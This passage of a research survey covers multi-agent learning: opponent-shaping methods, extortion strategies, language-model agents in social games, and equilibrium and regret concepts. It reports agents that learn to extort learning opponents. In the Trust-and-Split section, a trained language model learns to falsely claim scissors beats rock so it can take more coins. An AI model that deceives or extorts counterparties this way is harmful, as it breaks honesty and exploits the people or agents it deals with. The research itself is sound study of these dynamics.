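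M-FOS could not use that lag against an opponent that could see its next policy and best-respond to it. It learned extortion instead, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In the simplified game, for example, player 1 could cooperate five times out of seven after player 2 cooperates, and never after player 2 defects. Since 5/7 is more than one half, player 2's best response is to always cooperate. Player 1 then averages −0.71 and player 2 averages −1.57, so player 1 gains three times as much as player 2 compared with mutual defection. M-FOS also averaged −0.71 against the best-responding opponent.

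In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 each for two PPO learners. To make M-FOS agents cooperate with each other, Lu and colleagues first trained them against ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents.

Shaper, a later method from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), also learned policies resembling extortion in long prisoner's dilemmas and in the Coin Game.

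### Training against a best response

An opponent that keeps learning will eventually come close to a best response, so an agent could train directly against an opponent that plays one. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) does this with a second network, the detective, which learns to best-respond to many versions of the agent.

To react to changes in the agent's policy, the detective simulates short continuations of the Coin Game between the agent and a random player before each move, and uses the results as input. The agent then learns from how each change to its policy affects both its own moves and the detective's reply. PSRO also trains against best responses, but it freezes them first, so its learner doesn't learn to account for how they would change.

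The agent acts as the leader in a commitment problem and learns to make cooperation the detective's best response. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat.

In the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues compared their Best Response Shaping agents with agents trained by POLA, an improved version of LOLA that does not depend on how the network represents the policy (*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2022). They used tree search to approximate a best response to each trained agent. The search always cooperated with the Best Response Shaping agents, but it sometimes defected against the POLA agents because doing so earned it more.

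| Coin Game result | Best Response Shaping | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| Score with own copy (0.34 is full cooperation) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Score against a player who always defects | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Defects after the other method's agent answers its cooperation with defection | 84% | 31% |

POLA did better against an opponent that always defected, partly because it was less likely to cooperate. This also lowered its score when it played with a copy of itself.

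Best Response Shaping also needs self-play. Without it, the agents in the prisoner's dilemma defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat, so two of them never cooperated with each other. With exact returns, they learned extortion. A best-responding opponent accepts some unfairness, and an agent that meets only such opponents learns to exploit this.

### Aligning advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy-gradient update. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the policy's average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A₁ at time t with

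A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ over k < t of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

A₂ is the opponent's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β measures how strongly the opponent favours actions that earn it more. The sum in brackets gives more weight to recent rounds and is positive if they have gone well for the agent.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the opponent, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum of the agent's past advantages is +2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the sum is −2, the total is −3, and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns to help an opponent who has treated it well and to hurt one who has not. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's extra term has a similar form, under some conditions on how the policies are represented.

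Agents trained this way learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in 16-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player who always cooperates, and a player who always defects could not exploit them.

The method also worked in Commons Harvest, where seven agents share six apple bushes and apples stop growing back if the agents pick a patch bare. Five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. The best of ten training runs scored 1.63, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a greedy agent with long training scores 1. None of the other methods averaged more than 0.94. But the update uses the other agents' advantages, so the trainer needs to know their rewards.

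### Language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open language models in three games with ordinary reinforcement learning, and every model ended up playing greedily. Language models might be expected to cooperate more readily than networks trained from scratch because they learn from human text. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started out partly cooperative and drifted towards defection. The researchers had labelled the actions A and B to hide which game it was.

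Another of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires the players to communicate. Each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins each should take. The best joint plan is to reveal the hands honestly and give all the coins to the player who values them more. The table shows average rewards per round for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

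| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on both players' total reward | Same | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on both players' total reward | Ordinary training | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Same | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary training | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the total reward were the best partners but also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less joint reward but lost little to greedy players.

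Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to exploit frozen models. The agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, learned to claim that scissors beats rock and to ask for more coins, and the larger model accepted this. The agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

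Language models can also be trained to exploit opponents by shaping how they learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS to a model with 2 billion parameters. The opponent updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of outcomes so far. In a prisoner's dilemma where two ordinary learners earned 1 each per round, the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10.

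The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so its policy was far from a best response. A more thorough learner would probably have escaped. The same method led pairs out of a bad equilibrium in a stag hunt, where hunting the stag pays most but only if both players do it. Ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent averaged 3.96 each.

### Adapting within a game

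A model that reads the whole history of a game can adapt to its opponent without changing its parameters, as AlphaExploitem did in poker. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability can lead to cooperation without a special shaping method.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain when agents that account for each other's learning cooperate. The best strategy against an ordinary learner is extortion, which makes the learner cooperate more. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating.

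Weis and colleagues trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half of the games were against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with random probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms. When the researchers removed the fixed policies, or told each agent who its opponent was, the agents learned to defect.

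The researchers then tested each step of the explanation separately:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to identify its opponent and play a best response within the game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative.

In this setup, an agent that best-responds quickly can be extorted, because its opponent can predict what it will give in to. When both agents can be influenced in this way, it also allows them to cooperate.

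### Whether shaping ends in cooperation

What a shaper learns depends on its training partners. M-FOS, Best Response Shaping without self-play, and the language-model shaper all learned to take more than an equal share of the reward from opponents that only adapted. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, the designers mostly got cooperation by training shapers with each other or with copies of themselves, or by changing the shaper's reward. In the stag hunt, the language-model shaper cooperated without these changes to training or reward, because hunting the stag together gave it the highest reward. A company that wanted an exploitative agent could leave the changes out. Lu and colleagues note that the victim could in principle resist by punishing the extorting agent until it changes its policy, but an ordinary learner does not look that far ahead.

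Most of the evidence comes from two-player games with simple payoffs. Commons Harvest is an exception, though its published score is for the best of ten runs. Aghajohari and colleagues say that extending their method beyond two players is not straightforward. They mention treating all the opponents as one combined detective but have not studied this.

Shapers that meet each other may also fail to settle on cooperation. Aghajohari and colleagues tested six POLA agents that differed only in random seed. Two exploited the others and could not cooperate with themselves, while the other four cooperated but were exploited. In Chicken, the advantage went to whichever agent applied pressure first. M-FOS averaged −0.94 against LOLA when M-FOS had to start from a random policy, because after its first update LOLA drove straight instead of swerving. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy,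 it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term in Advantage Alignment is zero at any Nash equilibrium, which avoids one kind of instability. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not move a pair of agents away from it once they have settled there.

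## Should learners aim for an equilibrium?

Fictitious play, PSRO and regularised self-play aim for a Nash equilibrium, and researchers usually judge them by how close they get to one. An equilibrium is a good target in two-player zero-sum games. In other games it guarantees much less, learners may never reach one, and two agents that have each learned one may still perform badly together.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

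In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. Equilibria are also interchangeable. If two players learn different equilibria, their policies still form an equilibrium together, so neither has to know which one the other learned.

Neither property holds in general-sum games. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) uses the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends each choose a concert without consulting the other. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

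| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, both players going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. If player 1 has learned the Bach equilibrium and player 2 the Stravinsky one, they go to different concerts and both get 0, even though each plays its part in an equilibrium.

In a third equilibrium, each player goes to its favourite concert two thirds of the time, and both average 2/3. But player 1 averages only 1/3 with this policy if player 2 always goes to Stravinsky. Player 1 could guarantee an average of 2/3 by going to Bach one third of the time, since this earns 2 × 1/3 if player 2 picks Bach and 1 × 2/3 if player 2 picks Stravinsky. A player who cares most about the worst case should therefore not play the equilibrium policy.

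Zero-sum payoffs do not restore the guarantee when there are three players. If we add a third player to the concert game who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the friends' total, the game becomes zero-sum, but the friends can still miss each other.

In a three-player game, two players can also cooperate against the third. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from both of the others pays each of them 1. If all three toss a coin to choose, they are in equilibrium and each averages 0. But if two players secretly agree to make the same random choice each time, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per game, whatever it does. This can happen because equilibrium only means that no player can gain by changing its policy alone.

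### Do learners reach one?

Independent learners usually adjust their policies using only their own payoffs and what the other players do. Game theorists call such learning rules uncoupled. Ordinary policy-gradient learners are uncoupled, but LOLA is not, because it uses the opponent's return to predict the opponent's next learning step.

In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that for every uncoupled learning rule of a broad kind, there is some game in which play does not settle at a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoffs. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues, 2024) states that the theorem covers deterministic rules that run in continuous time and satisfy certain regularity conditions. Such a rule may still reach an equilibrium in particular kinds of game. In a two-player zero-sum game,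 for example, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's, and regularised self-play can converge.

Learning rules that use randomness can get around the theorem. In regret testing, a method by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, a player keeps its policy if that policy has recently earned nearly as much as the best one would have. Otherwise it draws a new policy at random. Eventually all the players happen to draw policies close to an equilibrium, and then they tend to stay there. Reaching that point can take a very long time. In rock-paper-scissors, if two players draw policies uniformly at random, the chance that both give every move a probability within one percentage point of one-third is about one in 2.8 million.

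Yongacoglu and colleagues study sequences of policies in which any player who is already best-responding keeps its policy, while the other players may switch to any policy. They prove that, from any starting point in any finite one-round game, at least one such sequence ends at a Nash equilibrium.

The sequence in their proof does not improve the players' rewards step by step. Only players who are not best-responding may change their policies, so they first switch to policies that stop other players from best-responding too. Once nobody is best-responding, all the players can switch to an equilibrium together. If some players keep best-responding whatever the others do, the others can switch to an equilibrium in which those players keep their current policies.

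Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works:

| Step | Player A | Player B | A's average reward | Who is best-responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | −1 | B |
| 2 | half paper, half scissors | paper | 0.5 | neither |
| 3 | one third each | one third each | 0 | both |

If A had switched to its best response, scissors, B would have had to move next, and the usual cycle would have begun. A's last move, to the equal mixture, also lowers its own reward from 0.5 to 0 against B's current policy of always playing paper. A learner that accepted only changes that raised its reward would never make that move.

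Yongacoglu and colleagues stress that they construct the sequence with full knowledge of the game and that it is not a learning algorithm. The theorem shows that random exploration can always reach an equilibrium, but not that it will reach one in a reasonable time.

There is also good reason to doubt that any learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly. If a learning rule reached an equilibrium quickly in every game, simulating the learners would be such a method. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because linear programming solves them quickly.

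Finding an equilibrium can be easier when a game is repeated. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) cite a fast algorithm from 2003 for two players who care about their long-run average payoffs. It uses the threats behind the folk theorem to sustain an equilibrium. With three players who discount the future, finding an equilibrium of the repeated game is PPAD-hard again.

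### Players who learn to predict each other

A player with a memory could learn to predict the opponent's whole strategy and best-respond to the prediction. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who do this, starting with beliefs about each other's strategies and updating them by Bayes' rule, end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result depends on a "grain of truth" assumption, that no player gives probability zero to anything that can actually happen.

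This assumption is stronger than it looks, because the opponent is also learning and a player's initial beliefs must allow for how it learns. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the assumption often conflicts with the other requirement, that players best-respond exactly after every possible history.

Matching pennies, in which player 1 wins if two coins match and player 2 wins if they differ, illustrates the difficulty. If player 2 can predict player 1's next move, player 2 will beat it, and player 1, expecting this, will want to switch. Both players can be content only if each expects the other to toss a fair coin. But then every move is equally good, so best-responding gives neither player a reason to toss a fair coin.

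Thomas Norman argued in 2022 that players need to predict and best-respond only along the path that play actually takes. This removes the conflict in many games, but not in a class called MM*, which includes rock-paper-scissors. In an MM* game, every player would earn less by openly committing to a single action than it can secure by randomising. For example, a player who openly commits to rock loses 1 per game, while one who plays all three actions with equal probability secures an average of 0.

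*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this argument to language models. These models do not reliably pick the action with the highest expected payoff. Kang therefore assumes that, after each round, the model samples one guess about the opponent's strategy, in proportion to the probability it assigns to each, and plays a best response to that guess.

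If payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss from acting on one guess is at most the probability that two independent draws from the model would differ. If the model gives one strategy a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, the bound is 0.18. At 99 and 1 percent, it is about 0.02. The loss therefore approaches zero as the model's probability for one opponent strategy approaches 1, and Kang proves that play then comes close to an equilibrium of the rest of the game.

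The proof assumes that the game is not MM* and that each player considers a finite list of strategies containing the opponent's true one. The opponent's true strategy includes how it guesses and responds, so a list of simple strategies such as "always defect" would not contain it. The theorem therefore does not resolve Nachbar's difficulty for language models in general.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky. The table compares three ways of choosing an action. The middle column counts any equilibrium action late in the game, including mutual defection. For the last two columns, the prompt described a particular cooperative plan and told the model to expect the opponent to follow it. For the last column, Kang also hid the payoffs, so the model had to learn them from noisy rewards.

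| How the model chooses | Plays some equilibrium action | Follows the cooperative plan | Follows it with hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predicts the next move, then acts | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Guesses the opponent's strategy, then simulates replies | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The good results in the last row depend on help that a deployed agent might not have. The model chose its guess from a supplied list, and a program simulated the candidate replies and picked the best. Both players were also copies of one model with the same list and prompt. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a cooperative plan when it has this support and expects the plan, but not that models from different companies would settle on the same plan by themselves.

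### Equilibria among limited agents

A learner may also have no equilibrium to find, because the agents cannot play every policy. Bowling and Veloso define a restricted equilibrium as a set of policies in which no agent can gain by switching to another policy it can play. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who can each play only a fixed move have no restricted equilibrium. Q-learning, on which DQN is based, learns deterministic policies, so two Q-learners cannot both converge in that game.

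Limits do not always have this effect. Suppose player 2 in rock-paper-scissors must play paper exactly half the time but can divide the other half freely between rock and scissors. At the restricted equilibrium, player 2 plays rock 1/3 of the time and scissors 1/6. Player 1 plays paper 1/3 of the time and scissors 2/3, and wins an average of 1/6 per game. Bowling and Veloso prove that a one-round game always has a restricted equilibrium if each player's set of available policies is convex, meaning that the player can also play any weighted average of two policies in the set.

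In games with several states, convexity is not enough. In a simplified version of their counterexample, player 2 first enters a left or a right room. Inside, player 2 chooses left or right again, while player 1 chooses up or down. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 in any of these cases:

- Player 2's two choices differ.
- Player 2 chose left twice and player 1 chose up.
- Player 2 chose right twice and player 1 chose down.

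Each player has to use the same probabilities in every state, so player 2 cannot randomise over the rooms and then reliably repeat its choice. Randomising only loses player 2 points, so its best response is always to go left both times or right both times. But if player 2 always goes left, player 1 should always choose up. Player 2 should then always go right, player 1 should switch to down, and player 2 should go back to left. If player 1 tosses a coin instead, player 2 still picks one side for certain, and player 1 then gains by no longer randomising. Player 1 can guarantee itself an average of at most 1/2, by tossing a coin, while player 2 can hold player 1 to no lower than 3/4, also by tossing a coin. Because these two figures differ, this restricted game has no value and no equilibrium.

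A neural network limits an agent in a similar way. The same parameters produce the action probabilities in every situation, so changing the policy in one situation usually changes it in others. Bowling and Veloso prove that a restricted equilibrium exists, at least with discounted rewards, if each player can adjust its probabilities separately in every state within a convex range. Unlike a lookup table, a network generally does not allow this, so a self-play run that never settles may have no equilibrium among the policies its network can represent.

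How much this matters in practice is unclear. If the networks are large enough to come close to an equilibrium of the full game, the game restricted to policies they can represent has an approximate equilibrium. Choosing a whole policy at random before each game also helps. If player 2 tosses a coin before the game to choose between "always left" and "always right", its two choices always match. Player 1 can then average at most 1/2, and can guarantee that average. PSRO randomises this way by drawing one stored network per game, although this probably made its policies easier to exploit in Leduc poker.

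### What the learner is for

Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager argued in a 2007 survey, *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, that researchers often propose learning rules without stating their purpose. They distinguish five:

- **Computing** a property of the game, such as an equilibrium. The programmer controls all the players, and learning is just a method of calculation.
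- **Describing** how people or other natural learners behave.
- **Finding** which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other.
- **Controlling a team** whose members share a reward.
- **Earning a high reward** for one agent among independent ones.

Failing to reach an equilibrium is a serious fault for the first purpose, but not necessarily for the others. If people cycle in rock-paper-scissors, a good model of their play should cycle too. A team's designer controls every member, so they can choose the best joint policy directly. For a single agent among strangers, convergence matters only if it raises the agent's reward.

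### Low regret

Low regret is easier to achieve than a Nash equilibrium, and it is a suitable goal whether the aim is to compute a solution or to earn a high payoff. In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell published regret matching, a rule that drives a player's regret to zero without using the other players' payoffs. If all players use it, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 impossibility theorem therefore concerns the stricter target, Nash equilibrium. Rules that reduce only ordinary regret lead to the weaker coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deciding beforehand to play one fixed action throughout.

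In two-player zero-sum games, low regret also makes the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the result can be good or poor, because a game's correlated equilibria can differ as widely as they did in the matching game.

The larger weakness of ordinary regret, already seen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is that it doesn't account for how opponents react. Liu and colleagues propose replacing it with repeated policy regret. Policy regret accounts for opponents' responses to the alternative strategy, and repeated policy regret also lets that strategy change over time.

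In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. When both players use tit-for-tat, each has an ordinary regret of 0.4 per round, but a repeated policy regret of at most 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts. A player can gain only by defecting in the last round, because the response to an earlier defection takes away more than the defection gained.

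But no learner can keep this regret low against every opponent. Suppose the learner's opening move determines whether the opponent cooperates forever or defects forever, and the learner does not know which move will earn cooperation. Liu and colleagues prove that for any learner there is an opponent of this kind that defects forever with probability at least one half, even though a different opening move would have earned permanent cooperation. Keeping regret low therefore requires opponents that forget the distant past to some extent. The strategies the learner is compared with must forget it too, and must not change too quickly.

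One of their algorithms has a guarantee only against opponents that hardly react to the history. With two players, no change in the history may alter the probability of any action by more than a factor of 8/7, so an opponent that cooperates 70 percent of the time after one history must cooperate at least 61 percent of the time after every other. This excludes tit-for-tat, the strategy that motivated the new measure. A second algorithm allows a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes acts at random, but it requires that opponents change their strategies only slowly.

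If every player keeps their repeated policy regret low, repeating their strategies gives an approximate equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Liu and colleagues ran a simplified version of the method on a stag hunt from 10,000 random starting points. They report that it encouraged players to reach the better equilibrium, in which each gets 1 instead of 0.5.

### Criteria for a single agent

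Other researchers have specified what a single learner should achieve against particular kinds of opponent. In *AWESOME* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm require, at minimum, that a learner find a best response to opponents whose policies do not change, and that it converge to a Nash equilibrium when it plays copies of itself.

Their algorithm's name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". It works as follows:

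1. Compute an equilibrium of the one-round game and start playing it.
2. After a block of rounds, compare how often each player chose each action with the equilibrium frequencies. Continue if they are close enough.
3. If they are not, look for a best response to the other players' recent behaviour, provided their action frequencies stay nearly the same from one block to the next.
4. If the frequencies shift, forget everything and start again.

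The blocks grow longer and the tests stricter, so that chance fluctuations eventually stop causing restarts. This was the first algorithm to meet both requirements in all finite repeated games. However, it assumes that the players know the game, can compute an equilibrium, and all compute the same one. Copies of one program can satisfy the last condition, but the guarantee would no longer apply if two separately written versions picked different equilibria of Bach or Stravinsky.

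Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), object to requiring that a learner settle on a fixed policy. Two players who use tit-for-tat do better in the prisoner's dilemma than the equilibrium of a single round. In Chicken with payoffs of 4 and 1 when one player dares and the other yields, and 2 each when both yield, taking turns gives both players an average of 2.5. They propose three requirements on the learner's average reward instead:

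- **Targeted optimality:** against a chosen class of opponents, earn nearly as much as a best response would.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, earn nearly as much as in the player's worst equilibrium, leaving out any equilibrium that another one improves on for some player without hurting anyone.
- **Safety:** against anyone else, earn nearly as much as the player can guarantee.

The learner must also reach these rewards with high probability within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required. The designer chooses the target class, such as all fixed policies or all automata with at most ten states.

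Their algorithm for opponents with fixed policies begins by playing the mixture that a leader would commit to. It tests whether the opponent is giving way and behaving stably, then picks a strategy for the rest of the game. If its average reward falls below the safe level, it temporarily switches to the policy with the best worst case. In a tournament over many types of two-player game, each lasting 200,000 rounds, it scored higher than any other algorithm against every opponent except itself. Against it, a player that always kept to the leader's mixture scored higher. When each algorithm played a copy of itself, it came a close second.

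A learner that others exploit can meet the requirements. In Chicken, a player can guarantee only 1, by yielding. If the opponent always dares, it gets 4, while the learner satisfies both safety and targeted optimality with 1. Powers and Shoham's own learner always yielded to an opponent that committed this way. Compatibility is also weak if it refers to equilibria of a single round. In their prisoner's dilemma, two copies would then satisfy it by getting only 1 each, although tit-for-tat would give them 3.

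### When the learning rules are in equilibrium

In 2002 Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed applying the idea of an equilibrium to the learning rules themselves. In a learning equilibrium, no player can earn more by switching to a different learning rule while the others keep theirs. The players' policies need not converge.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma results from the last section, a player in a pair of ordinary learners or a pair of LOLA learners would earn more by switching to model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), so neither pair is in equilibrium. In a pair of M-FOS agents, a player who switched to LOLA or ordinary learning would lower its average reward from about −1 to about −2.1. Among these three rules, M-FOS is the best choice whichever one the other player uses, although a fourth rule might beat it.

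This test also shows why a designer might care more about learning equilibria than equilibrium policies. A company deploying an agent chooses its learning rule, and competitors can respond by choosing theirs. If the rules are not in equilibrium, at least one company has a reason to replace its agent.

### Agents from different designers

There are usually many learning equilibria, because the folk theorem applies to patient learners too. Jesse Clifton's essay *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* considers developers who build their agents separately. Each developer may train its agents to be fair and to punish unfairness, and each population may settle into an equilibrium that works well among its own agents. But agents from the two populations can do arbitrarily badly when they meet.

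Clifton's example is an asymmetric version of Chicken. The players could alternate equally between two outcomes, which gives player 1 an average of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5, or play one outcome twelve times for every seven of the other, so that both earn the same. Threats of punishment can sustain either arrangement. If one agent enforces turn-taking and the other enforces equal payoffs, they punish each other, like the two systems with different ideas of fairness in the commitment race. The lever game has the same structure, but mismatched players lose only the reward they would have shared.

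Agents can also clash because they start with different beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens to destroy something worth 100 to another agent unless that agent hands over 20. The target should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 20 percent likely to be real. A threatener that expects the target to put that chance at 50 percent will make the threat. But if the target actually puts it at 10 percent, it will refuse, and a threatener that is truly committed will carry out the threat, leaving both worse off than if no threat had been made. In Clifton's model, threats are never carried out when the two agents share the same estimate.

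A new agent can also change which equilibrium the others end up in. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that deploying a powerful optimiser changes everyone else's incentives, and that small details such as its timing or scale could tip a market or an institution into a bad equilibrium that is hard to leave. In their main example, which is hypothetical, competing booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations, restaurants respond by overbooking, and the tables stay empty. They use "cooperation" for the process by which a society selects good equilibria, which may never settle on one. They draw on models of tipping points and examples such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, but do not estimate how often deployment would have this effect.

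Clifton suggests that developers could coordinate before deployment by building one agent together, choosing a matching set of agents, or agreeing, only for the most dangerous encounters, on bargaining rules and a way to form shared estimates. A commenter on the essay objects that developers who can coordinate fully might as well deploy a single agent, and that the real difficulty is not knowing who the other agent is. The limited agreement is meant for developers who cannot coordinate fully, but it still requires the agents to recognise when a dangerous encounter has begun, and Clifton leaves open how they would do so.
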